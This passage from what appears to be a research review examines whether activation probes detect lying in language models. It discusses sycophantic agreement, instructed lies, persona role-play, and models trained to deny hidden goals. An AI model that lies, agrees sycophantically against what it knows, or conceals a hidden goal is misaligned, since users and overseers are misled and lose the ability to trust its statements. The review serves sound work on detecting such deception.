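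Sincere answers cannot explain AUROCs well below 0.5, because the formula never gives a value under 0.5. The AUROC of 0.13 that Moustafa and colleagues report for denials of hazardous knowledge must therefore have another cause.

### Competing definitions

Under the default-assistant standard of von Klinski and colleagues, researchers don't need to establish what a persona believes. A flat-earther persona counts as lying about the shape of the Earth even if it is sincere in character. This gives researchers labels they can check, but it also counts Gemini as lying when it claims to be Qwen, even if the prompt changed its belief.

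The standard can also miss lies that the assistant was trained to tell. A model trained to deny a hidden goal may deny it whenever it is asked, even in a neutral conversation. The denial is then its default answer, so it counts as honest unless researchers treat the training as an incentive to lie.

Another option is to call a statement a lie only if there are signs that the model believes the contrary. Cooney and colleagues require the model to hold that belief in the same context as the lie, while some earlier work accepts a belief held in any context. A model that says the earth is flat while playing a flat-earther, but would answer correctly in another conversation, is lying by the looser standard but perhaps not by the stricter one.

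Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may clearly establish the fact, for example through a web search result. The model may give the true answer once researchers remove the pressure to lie and change as little else as possible. Or the model may have been trained on text that it could predict well only by learning the fact.

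These rules can settle some disputed cases. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' scenarios, a model acting as a drug company's spokesperson blames a recall on a packaging defect. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model might sincerely hold different beliefs while playing such a part. But the reason given in the model's prompt was possible contamination, so the model is lying by Hollinsworth and colleagues' first rule. The second rule is weaker because it has researchers remove the pressure, which may be what changed the model's belief.

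### The circularity of verifying a hidden belief

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of known lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test sets from lies that some method can expose. The lies that matter most may be those that no method exposes, and a detector could do well on every verified lie and still miss them.

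The problem is worst when the evidence of a model's belief comes from its activations. If one probe establishes that a model believes the sky is blue, and a second detects its lie that the sky is green, both may be measuring the same thing. Evidence from behaviour is more independent. Cooney and colleagues took models trained to hide their knowledge of the user's gender and asked them to translate sentences into French, where the grammar can reveal it. But this still selects for lies where the hidden belief shows in other behaviour. Cooney and colleagues also suggest that making a belief visible to one method may make it easier for other methods to detect.

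Knowing how a model was trained can help establish whether its false statements are lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, where training had given only one of them that goal. The text of the denials could not show which model was lying, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe may have detected some other effect of the training, but the result is some evidence both that the lying model believed it had the goal and that lying about it leaves a signal. Successful transfer is therefore more informative than failed transfer, which could mean that either the belief or the signal was missing.

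### Asking only about harm

Researchers could also set aside what a model believes and ask only whether a detector catches harmful falsehoods. Shanahan and colleagues observe that learning the chatbot was only playing a role is no help to a user tricked into sending real money to a real bank account. Cooney and colleagues call a modest version of this approach the "weak hope", in which a detector is one auditing tool among several and is useful even if it only picks up general misbehaviour. Their "strong hope" is that detectors can support claims such as being 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a particular goal, which requires evidence about the model's beliefs.

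Detectors are easier to judge when the model's beliefs are ignored, but the results are then little evidence about whether these behaviours share an internal signal. A detector could catch harmful falsehoods by checking facts on the web, without reading anything inside the model. It would also have to catch honest mistakes, which should not trigger a signal that the model knows its statement is false.

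The choice of definition decides whether a low score from a lie detector is a failure:

| Answer that receives a low score | Lies contradict the default assistant | Lies contradict a belief held in the same context | Only harmful falsehoods matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat-earther persona says the Earth is flat | failure | failure only if the model still takes the Earth to be round | failure if it could harm a user |
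| A model gives up a consistently correct answer for an expert's wrong one | failure | correct if the expert persuaded it | failure if harmful |
| A model trained to deny its hidden goal always denies it | correct | failure if it knows of the goal | failure if the goal is dangerous |
| A model with old training data names the wrong world champions | correct | correct | failure if harmful |

If a probe trained on instructed lies does not flag the flat-earther, that therefore counts against a shared signal by the default-assistant standard. By the same-context standard, it counts against one only if other evidence shows that the model still believed the Earth was round. If the probe does flag the flat-earther, someone who thinks the model adopted the persona's belief must call that a false positive, while someone who expects a shared signal can take it as evidence that the model kept its original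 belief.

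## Does sycophantic agreement carry the same signal as a lie?

A user writes, "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney. Am I correct?", and a model that would otherwise answer "Canberra" says yes. Pandey calls this "blind agreement" if nothing in the model's activations marked the claim as false, and "registered-but-overridden" if something did but later steps produced a yes anyway. A detector built from instructed lies might also catch the sycophantic answer in the second case, but in the first it would have no signal to detect.

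A third possibility is that the user persuaded the model, which *BASIL* (2025) would call a rational update. If so, the model should trust a professor more than a beginner, but *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found little difference in seven small models. They agreed with wrong answers to exam questions 64% of the time on average, and the user's claimed expertise changed the rate in any one model by at most about 4 percentage points. Changing "they believe" to "I believe" had a larger effect, increasing agreement even when the person's claimed expertise stayed the same. Persuasion therefore seems a poor explanation for these models' agreement, though larger models may weigh expertise differently.

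### Attention heads and instructed lies

Most of the evidence on the two accounts concerns attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, combines information from them using those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 208 heads, and Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120. Researchers test what a head does by silencing it, which means replacing its output with zeros or an average. They can also use activation patching, which means copying the head's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

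*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) used patching to find attention heads involved in instructed lies. When told to lie about whether simple statements were true, Llama-2-70b-chat gave the right answer only 2% of the time. Pasting in the outputs of all heads in layers 19 to 23 from an honest run raised this to 63%, and pasting in the outputs of just 46 of those heads, 0.9% of the model's total, raised it to 83%. The researchers chose the 46 heads using 50 statements about science, and patching the same heads worked less well on other topics, with 72% accuracy on companies and 40% on inventions.

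Campbell and colleagues also trained probes on the outputs of single heads. Some probes that separated true from false statements under an honest prompt were up to 90% accurate under a lying prompt, but only in the earlier layers. After about layer 23, accuracy fell as low as 10%, which means the probes labelled most true statements false and most false statements true. They suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the estimate. Alternatively, the late layers may just represent the word the model is about to write, which in a lie is the wrong one.

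Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found that disabling 12 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced instructed lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. Much of the computation behind a lie takes place before the reply, at the fixed tokens that a chat template inserts after the user's question. At these tokens, the model combines the subject of the question with words such as "lie" at around layers 10 to 12, and the last token before the reply draws on the result at around layer 13. Huan and colleagues did not see this pattern when the model told the truth. A probe applied only to the words of the reply could miss the stage where the model prepares the lie.

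Both studies used an instruction to lie, so some of these heads may carry out instructions in general. A sycophantic model is given no instruction to lie.

### How a stated opinion changes the answer

Wang and colleagues tracked which answer the model favoured at each layer using the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output step to earlier layers. When Llama-3.1-8B saw only the question, it came to favour the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19. When the user had stated a wrong answer, it came to favour that one instead. Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but they also report that the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer when an opinion was present, which is closer to blind agreement than to an override.

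They also swapped activations between prompts with and without an opinion, which made the model more or less sycophantic, as expected. In Llama, they did this at the last layer (32), where the activations nearly determine the output, so we learn little more from the swap about how the model arrived at its answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a user's wrong opinion takes effect at an earlier layer than a swap of the answer letters. They compared three versions of a multiple-choice question: a plain one, one with a wrong opinion from the user, and one with the letters of two options swapped. The swap changes which letter the model should choose without pressing it to agree, so it helps separate the effect of an opinion from the ordinary process of finding an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching in activations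 from the plain version began to undo the effect of the opinion at around layer 12, but undid the effect of the swap only from layer 17 onwards.

Some attention heads before layer 17 carry the user's answer but little information about the correct one. Later heads, which normally retrieve the correct answer, retrieve the user's answer instead. In Llama, silencing a few of these early "opinion heads" removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads carried the user's opinion.

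The opinion heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same in each of three variations: when the model had to write out its answer, when the user disagreed only after the model had answered correctly, and when the user described the answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen.

On this account, the user's opinion diverts the model's search for an answer, and the model may never check whether the user is right. But Chen and colleagues looked for the correct answer only in selected attention heads, and the logit lens detects only information that is nearly ready for output. The model could still represent the user's error elsewhere.

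### The same heads for agreeing and judging

Pandey compared the heads involved in sycophancy with those involved in other falsehoods, using three pairs of prompts:

- For sycophancy, the user proposes a wrong or a right answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?"
- For "factual lying", the prompt asks whether a statement containing a wrong or a right answer is true or false.
- For instructed lying, the prompt tells the model either that it is dishonest and must assert a given wrong answer, or that it is honest and must answer truthfully.

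The second name is misleading because that prompt contains no instruction to lie. Pandey uses "lying" for any signal that separates true assertions from false ones, which in this report is called a signal of falsity.

Pandey scores each head on each task by averaging its output at the last token of the "wrong" prompts, subtracting the average for the "right" prompts, and taking the length of the difference. Pandey then compares the top K heads for two tasks, where K is the square root of the number of heads N, rounded up. Two random sets of K heads would share K²/N heads on average, or about one. In Gemma-2-2B, with N = 208 and K = 15, sycophancy and true-or-false judgement shared 13 of their top 15 heads. Across twelve models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

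The overlap seems to depend on judging correctness. In Gemma-2-2B, another factual task that required this judgement also shared 13 of its top 15 heads with sycophancy, but the number fell to 5 when the task no longer required it.

Instructed lying overlapped less with sycophancy, sharing between 25% and 74% of its top heads in the seven models that Pandey tested. The rank correlation over all heads was higher, at 0.73 to 0.93, but most heads matter little to either task and can raise this figure. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the correlation was 0.89 although only 10 of the top 40 heads matched. The honest and dishonest prompts also differ in more than honesty, since the dishonest one contains a wrong answer and the honest one contains no answer.

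A head can score highly on this measure without affecting what the model writes. Pandey therefore ranked the heads again by patching each one and measuring the change in the output. In this ranking, sycophancy and true-or-false judgement shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Path patching is more precise than ordinary patching because it changes only what one head passes to another particular head, or directly to the output, rather than everything that depends on the head. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 such connections on sycophancy had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on true-or-false judgement. Over 216 connections common to all three tasks, the correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, they ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

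These correlations are very high for tasks with different prompts. But connections from the shared heads had far larger effects than the rest, so a few strong connections may account for most of the correlation. The results are good evidence that the tasks use some of the same machinery, but weaker evidence that they are alike in every step.

### Whether the model notices when it agrees

When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model's agreement with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions only changed from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge, and that sycophantic models "register the error and agree anyway".

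The rise in agreement must come mainly from the 72% of prompts on which the model had disagreed with the user. This suggests that these heads help the model correct users, but under both accounts a model can notice an error when it corrects one. The accounts differ on the other 28%, where the model already agreed with the user before any heads were silenced.

The head rankings have the same gap, because they average over all the wrong claims whether or not the model went along with them. Suppose that noticing an error moves the activations by a vector d, and that this never happens when the model agrees. With a sycophancy rate of 28%, the average difference between wrong and right claims would be

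0.72 × d + 0.28 × 0 = 0.72d

This vector is shorter than d but points in the same direction, so every head's score would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would not change. The overlap in Gemma-2-2B would therefore look the same even if every sycophantic answer were blind.

Qwen3-8B is more informative, because it agreed with every wrong claim in Pandey's held-out test. Its activations still differed between right and wrong claims, and 25 of its top 34 heads were the same for sycophancy and for judging statements true or false. A probe trained on its sycophancy prompts distinguished false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85. These results are the study's best evidence that a model can represent a claim as wrong and still agree with it.

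Even so, Qwen3-8B's agreement may not have been sycophantic. The model got only 50% of the true-or-false questions right, which is what it would score by always answering "true", so its agreement may reflect a similar tendency to say yes. Silencing its shared heads also lowered agreement by 61 points, whereas silencing Gemma-2-2B's shared heads raised it.

Pandey also used the logit lens to check whether the model favours the correct answer before agreeing with a wrong claim. He compared prompts where the model agreed with the claim to prompts where it resisted. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between the two groups was largest before the final layer and then shrank, which he interprets as the model detecting the error and then overriding that detection. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap grew until the last layer. The pattern in the two smaller models could also arise if they detected the error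 only on the prompts where they resisted. A preference for the correct answer in the middle layers, on prompts where the model went on to agree, would be clearer evidence of an override.

Other results compare models before and after training that made them less sycophantic. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training. It agreed with wrong claims 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 only fell from 57 to 51. Pandey also trained Mistral-7B not to agree with wrong claims, which lowered its rate from 28% to 2%, but the transfer of probes from sycophancy to false statements changed by less than 0.01. Post-training apparently changes how often a model agrees with a user's error more than it changes whether the model can detect the error.

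This seems to conflict with Ying and colleagues' finding that post-training separates sycophantic lies from plain falsehoods. Both findings can be right, because Pandey measures how a model represents the user's claim, while Ying and colleagues measure how it represents its own reply. Post-training could change how the model represents its reply without changing how it represents the user's claim.

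### Other kinds of agreement

Pandey found that, in five models, many of the shared heads were also involved in agreement on matters of taste, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". However, their combined direction for opinions had a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value with the direction for factual errors. For sycophancy and factual judgement, the average cosine within the top heads was between 0.43 and 0.81. The heads therefore seem to do more than produce agreement, since otherwise opinions and facts should give similar directions.

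The result for opinions may not hold for all models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that factual and opinion sycophancy have distinct representations in Llama-3.1-8B but a more unified representation in Gemma-3-12B.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguished three behaviours: agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and flattery. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical (cosine 0.99), but by layer 25 they were nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.07). Flattery had its own direction throughout. Steering towards agreement with false claims changed the rate of such agreement by 17 points on average across layers, and changed the other two behaviours by about one point at most.

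Vennemeyer and colleagues present this as evidence that sycophancy has several mechanisms, but it also bears on whether models notice errors. In both kinds of agreement the model repeats what the user said, and they differ mainly in whether the claim is false. A model that could not tell true claims from false ones would have no basis for telling the two kinds apart. However, the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims in these tests, so the researchers presumably had to supply the sycophantic replies. The activations may then reflect only that a sentence such as "18 − 12 = 5" is wrong. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

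Models also abandon correct answers when a user merely asks, "Are you sure?", which contains no false claim for the model to detect. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) was an early attempt to trace such reversals to particular attention heads. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophancy direction with a truth direction from earlier work. Steering against the sycophancy direction cut the share of correct answers that Llama-3.2-3B abandoned from 52% to 25%. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards truth made its answers more accurate, but it still gave in about as often.

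Genadi and colleagues conclude that accuracy and resistance to pressure have largely separate mechanisms. Within each head, they compared a direction towards giving up a correct answer with a direction towards truth, and found an average cosine of −0.22. A single signal would give a cosine of −1 because the two directions would be opposites, so −0.22 is weak alignment with the sign that a shared signal predicts. They also found that 32% of the top 32 heads were in common. That is not far below the 40% that Pandey found in Phi-4 and counted as sharing, although the two studies ranked heads differently.

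Chen and colleagues found that a model uses different attention heads when a user asks "Are you sure?" than when the user states an opinion, with only 4 of the top 10 in common. Several of the heads specific to "Are you sure?" carry the correct answer while the model is abandoning it, and the researchers suggest that these heads suppress it. A model that suppresses the correct answer seems closer to lying than one that never retrieves it. But the correct answer is also the model's own previous reply, which is still in the conversation, so these heads may only be tracking what the model said before.

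### Why Pandey and Ying seem to disagree

The apparent contradiction is mostly about probes. Pandey trained probes on sycophancy prompts and tested them on true and false statements. The AUROC was 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 in Mistral-7B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ying and colleagues' probes scored only 0.55 to 0.60 between sycophancy and plain facts. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

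| | Pandey | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | user wrong or user right | model changes its answer or keeps it |
| Activations | last token before the reply | average over the reply |
| Sycophantic examples | all wrong claims, whether or not the model agrees | only answers in which the model gave in |
| Prompt | trivia, "Am I correct?" | multiple-choice science, with an expert's answer |
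| Model | four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Depth of the probe | 85% of the way through the layers | about 41% |

Pandey attributes the gap to overfitting in Ying and colleagues' probes, and says that a difference of means avoids it. But the probes behind his figures of 0.83 to 0.85 are also logistic regressions on the full residual stream, much like those of Ying and colleagues, so the type of probe can't explain the gap. He also attributes the low overlap that Genadi and colleagues found to differences in prompt format, and says that his own tasks use identical templates. But his templates differ, since one asks "Am I correct?" and the other asks whether a statement is true or false.

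The difference in what is compared matters more. Before the reply begins, the model has not yet said anything false, so a probe at that point can detect that the *user* is wrong but not that the model is lying. It might also detect the word the model is about to write. Pandey found that the shared direction in Gemma-2-2B favours words such as "none" and "nothing" at one end and words such as "yes" and "agreed" at the other. A probe that detects a coming "no" would work both on a wrong claim that the model is about to correct and on a false statement that it is about to reject. This could not explain the result for Qwen3-8B, which agreed every time.

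Ying and colleagues' pairs also vary the user's claim, however, since the user names the model's first choice only in the honest case. If the model registered that the user was wrong, and the signal lasted into the reply, their probes for plain facts had a chance to find it. There are at least three reasons why they might have failed:

- The model may not register the error when it gives in.
- It may register the error before replying, and the signal may fade once the reply begins.
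- The signal may last, but probes trained on whole statements may miss it in a reply that only names a letter.

Chen and colleagues' results favour the first explanation, blind agreement, for multiple-choice questions. The prompt may matter, because "Am I correct?" calls for a check of the user's claim, whereas a multiple-choice question with an opinion attached calls only for an answer. Both explanations could be correct if a model registers the error but agrees anyway when asked "Am I correct?", and fails to register it when given a multiple-choice question.

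### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would use one model for both designs. Llama-3.3-70B is the obvious choice because both studies included it, and Pandey did not test probe transfer there. It rarely gives in, so the test would need many prompts. At the 8.5% rate that Ying and colleagues report, 500 sycophantic answers would take about 5,900. The steps would be:

1. Ask each question several times without an opinion, and keep the ones that the model answers correctly and confidently.
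2. Add a user who proposes either the right answer or a wrong one. Use both formats, "Am I correct?" and a plain request for the answer.
3. Record activations at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the reply, and sort the replies by whether the model agreed.
4. Train one probe on plain true and false statements and another on instructed lies, with replies in the same format as the sycophantic ones. Shuffle the options so that no letter predicts a lie.

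The important comparison is between agreeing with a wrong claim and agreeing with a right one. The model accepts the user's answer in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a coming yes or no. The accounts predict different results for a factual probe that works in this format:

| Account | Before the reply | During the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model never registers the error | chance | chance |
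| It registers the error, but the signal fades | well above chance | chance |
| It registers the error and the signal lasts | well above chance | well above chance |

If both scores are at chance but a probe trained on sycophantic answers succeeds, sycophancy has a signal of its own that plain facts do not share. If the instructed-lie probe succeeds during the reply, researchers could test whether it detects falsity or lying by running it on replies that repeat the user's mistake to correct it. In "You said Sydney, but the capital is Canberra", only a signal of falsity could appear at "Sydney".

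Silencing the opinion heads on prompts where the model agreed with the user's error would add a causal test. If a signal that the user is wrong appears only after the heads are silenced, the user's opinion had kept the model from detecting the error. If the signal was already present and silencing the heads changes only the answer, the model had detected the error but still agreed.

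## Role-play: the model's belief or the character's?

Suppose a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat. A probe that tracks the default assistant's beliefs should flag the sentence as false, and one that tracks the character's beliefs should not. Researchers can therefore test which beliefs a probe tracks without deciding whether the sentence is a lie, which depends on the definition of lying.

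If a shared signal of falsehood follows the character's beliefs rather than the model's, a detector that uses it will miss any falsehood the character believes.

### Fifteen characters

Von Klinski and colleagues gave three models (Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) short system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Of the 15 characters they used, five are types found in the real world, such as an astrologer, five are from fiction, such as a Harry Potter wizard, and five are from history, such as a medieval physician. The prompts described the character but never told the model what to answer.

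Three models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in character, and one researcher checked the answers by hand. They then ran eight earlier probes on the answers, along with a version of one of those probes adapted to chat.

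Most of the probes did well at first, but this test is easy to pass because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt. A probe that gave 1 to any reply after "flat-earther" and 0 to any reply after "helpful assistant" would get a perfect AUROC, whatever the replies said.

To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the same persona prompt. The flat-earther prompt now comes before the assistant's true answer in one example and before the character's false answer in the other, each presented as the model's own reply. A probe that reads only the prompt gives both the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the 15 characters:

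| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, without a chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Plain facts, as the model's replies | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 |
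| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Of the earlier probes that did well at first, only the one trained on plain facts as replies and the one trained on DolusChat kept performing well. The prompts in both training sets contain no information about whether the reply is true, so these probes could not have learned to rely on the prompt.

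The drops in score come from the persona prompt, not just from the pasted text. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.819.

A probe could still use one cue, tone of voice, to separate the assistant from the conspiracy theorist. The assistant appeals to evidence and expert consensus when it denies that the Moon landing was staged, while the conspiracy theorist calls the fakery obvious. Having each character state the truth in its own voice would remove this cue.

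### Truth against likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Under the persona prompt, a true answer is also improbable, contrary to the character's beliefs and inconsistent with the role. A probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth, so von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each.

The likelihood test is a game that awards a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds, most of them with wrong answers, the model is asked whether 11 is prime. The false answer, "no", is now more probable than "yes", so a probe that flags improbable text would flag "yes".

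In the persona-belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs would flag "42" as false, but not "13".

In the compliance test, the prompt contains an instruction to reply with a single number in square brackets, followed by the question 7 + 6. The true reply, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the false reply, "[11]", follows it. A probe that detects disobedience would flag the true reply.

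On Llama, the compliance test was the hardest. Eight of the nine earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly ranked the disobedient true answer as the lie. The ninth scored 0.956, but it hardly counts as a success because it scored 0.000 on persona belief. Fewer probes failed the likelihood test, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.399 and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000. Four of the nine scored above 0.99 on persona belief.

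Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that these confusions at least partly explain why probes fail under a persona prompt. But the compliance scores are poor predictors of which probes fail. The DolusChat probe had the lowest compliance score, 0.032, but reached 0.901 under the shared persona prompt. The model may represent breaking a rule about brackets differently from stepping out of character.

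The most puzzling result comes from the "Did you lie?" probe. On Gemma 4 it scored at least 0.99 on all three tests and 1.000 on the original persona answers, but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this to mean that there are more confusions to find.

One possible explanation is that the probe tracks whether the character is lying. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is saying something he believes is false, and might well admit to lying when asked. This would explain why a probe ranks the true answer as the lie. The Nora test counts against this explanation, because the same probe ranked "42" as honest although Nora rejects it. But Nora's prompt mentions one odd opinion and leaves the model free to ignore it, so the model may not have fully adopted her role. Checking what Gemma 4 replies to "Did you lie?" after each answer would be a simple way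 to find out.

### Training on questions that demand the wrong answer

The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple facts, split equally among three formats. The first two are affirmative and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, placed in the model's reply. In the third, the system prompt requires a wrong answer. For example, the model is told always to answer "no" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "yes" and "no" replies, and label "yes" as honest because it is correct.

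The earlier example of an activation with two entries, one for falsity and one for departing from the request, shows why this helps. False and true replies differ by (1, 1) when the user asks for a fact and by (1, −1) when the prompt demands a wrong answer. With two formats that ask for a fact and one that demands a wrong answer, the differences add up to

2 × (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (3, 1)

A difference-of-means probe with these weights gives an obedient false answer a score of 3 and a disobedient true one a score of 1, so it ranks them correctly. Without the third format, both would get the same score. Logistic regression can reduce the second weight further.

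The new probe scored 0.976 on Llama under the shared persona prompt, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. It scored at least 0.988 on the three tests in every model. Its success on compliance is unsurprising, since its training data contain the same conflict between truth and obedience. The persona scores are better evidence because those data contain no characters.

Much of the gain on Llama came from changing which token the probe reads. Von Klinski and colleagues started with the probe trained on plain facts, which scored 0.607 under the shared prompt when it read the last token of a statement. The score rose to 0.898 when the probe instead read the marker that ends the model's turn. Presenting the facts as chat replies made little difference (0.885), and adding the forced wrong answers raised the score to about 0.98. A probe trained on ordinary facts could apparently detect the signal,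 but more easily once the reply was complete.

Fictional characters were the hardest. The Harry Potter wizard scored 0.892 on Llama but only 0.693 on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models have read so much about fictional worlds that facts about those worlds are entangled with facts about the real world. The questions may also be less clear-cut. One asks the wizard whether a winged horse is a living animal. Within the story it is, which Ying and colleagues would class as a fictional truth.

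### Falsity that persists in character

These results support the idea that a signal of falsity persists when the model plays a different character. The flat-earther prompt changes Llama's answer about the shape of the Earth, but a direction learned from statements about cities and chemical symbols still separates the false answer from the true one in Llama's activations.

This does not show that the probe detects lying. The probe was trained only on labels for whether a reply is factually correct, and it flags a flat-earther character who sincerely believes what he says. It could pass the test even if the model did not represent that the model itself was asserting something it disbelieves. Every answer also appears in the model's own reply, so the test cannot show whether the probe would react the same way if a user said the Earth is flat.

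Von Klinski and colleagues did not try the new probe on sycophancy or strategic deception. Their likelihood test comes closest, because the model would earn a point for a false answer. But the researchers supplied the answers, and the prompt includes the correct one just before the reply, so a probe could succeed by comparing the reply with the correct answer. A model that chooses to deceive for a goal of its own may be very different.

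### What a deceptive instruction changes

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, studied a simpler role, a dishonest assistant. They asked models to judge statements "True" or "False" under a truthful, neutral or deceptive instruction. The deceptive instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97% to 10%. Mistral-7B mostly didn't follow it and still got 92% right.

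Long and colleagues then trained probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, taken at the last token before the reply. Under all three instructions, the probes predicted which word the model was about to write. The researchers infer that the model retains its knowledge of the fact and that later layers reverse the answer.

The inference is plausible, but the probe results don't establish it. The probes were trained to predict the model's answer rather than whether the statement was true. A model that obeys an order to lie answers "False" to true statements, so a probe can predict that answer from the model's representation of the truth, of the plan to reverse it, or of the answer it has already chosen. Long and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each instruction, so each probe could have found a different direction. Training a probe on one instruction and testing it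 on another would show whether the direction itself flips.

Their other method uses sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. They averaged these features over all the statements under each instruction. In Llama, the averages for truthful and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while the averages for truthful and neutral instructions stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A few features were active almost exclusively under either the truthful or the deceptive instruction.

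Both averages cover the same mixture of true and false statements, so the gap between them reflects the instruction rather than the truth of the statements. Some of these features may belong to a mechanism for lying, or they may just respond to the word "dishonest" in the prompt. Long and colleagues did not alter the features to see whether the model stopped lying. Their results are therefore better evidence that the instruction leaves a trace in the model than that a truth signal flips.

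### What Darwin believed

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked about belief more directly. They had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin and Thucydides, and compared two kinds of statement that are false today: those the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and those the character would have rejected. If a model takes on the character's beliefs, a probe should start to classify only the first kind as true.

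The probe was trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled its scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then made Llama-3.3-70B adopt the characters by increasingly thorough methods:

| Method | Shift of the false beliefs towards "true" | Defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% |
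| Character training from a written worldview | +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data, in this case bad medical advice. Its row covers different statements from the other rows, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. The +0.28 figure is for falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

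Ordinary role-play therefore changes the model's statements much more than the probe's readings. The fine-tuned model passed as its character 98% of the time, yet it usually backed down when told that many experts disagreed, often while staying in character. Deeper training seems to affect the model's internals more. After character training, Llama was also far more likely to deny modern facts that the character could not have known.

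Even a simple prompt lowered the probe's scores for all kinds of statement, but it lowered them less for falsehoods the character would have believed. This held for all 15 characters. Sturgeon and colleagues then trained a second probe on statements that are all false today, to separate those the character would have believed from those he would have rejected. It was 95% accurate, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. The model may therefore represent both what is true and what the character believes, in which case a probe can detect either one, depending on its training. The second probe could instead have learned to recognise outdated science, since discarded theories like the aether make up one set and not the other.

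Von Klinski and colleagues object that these statements are in the user's message, so the model might never have made them. But this placement helps distinguish falsity from lying, because a signal of lying should appear only when the statements are in the model's own reply. Sturgeon and colleagues report much the same results when they place the statements there, so their probe is probably detecting falsity, whoever the speaker is.

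### Drift over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions, then checked it at each turn of longer conversations. In one of these, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

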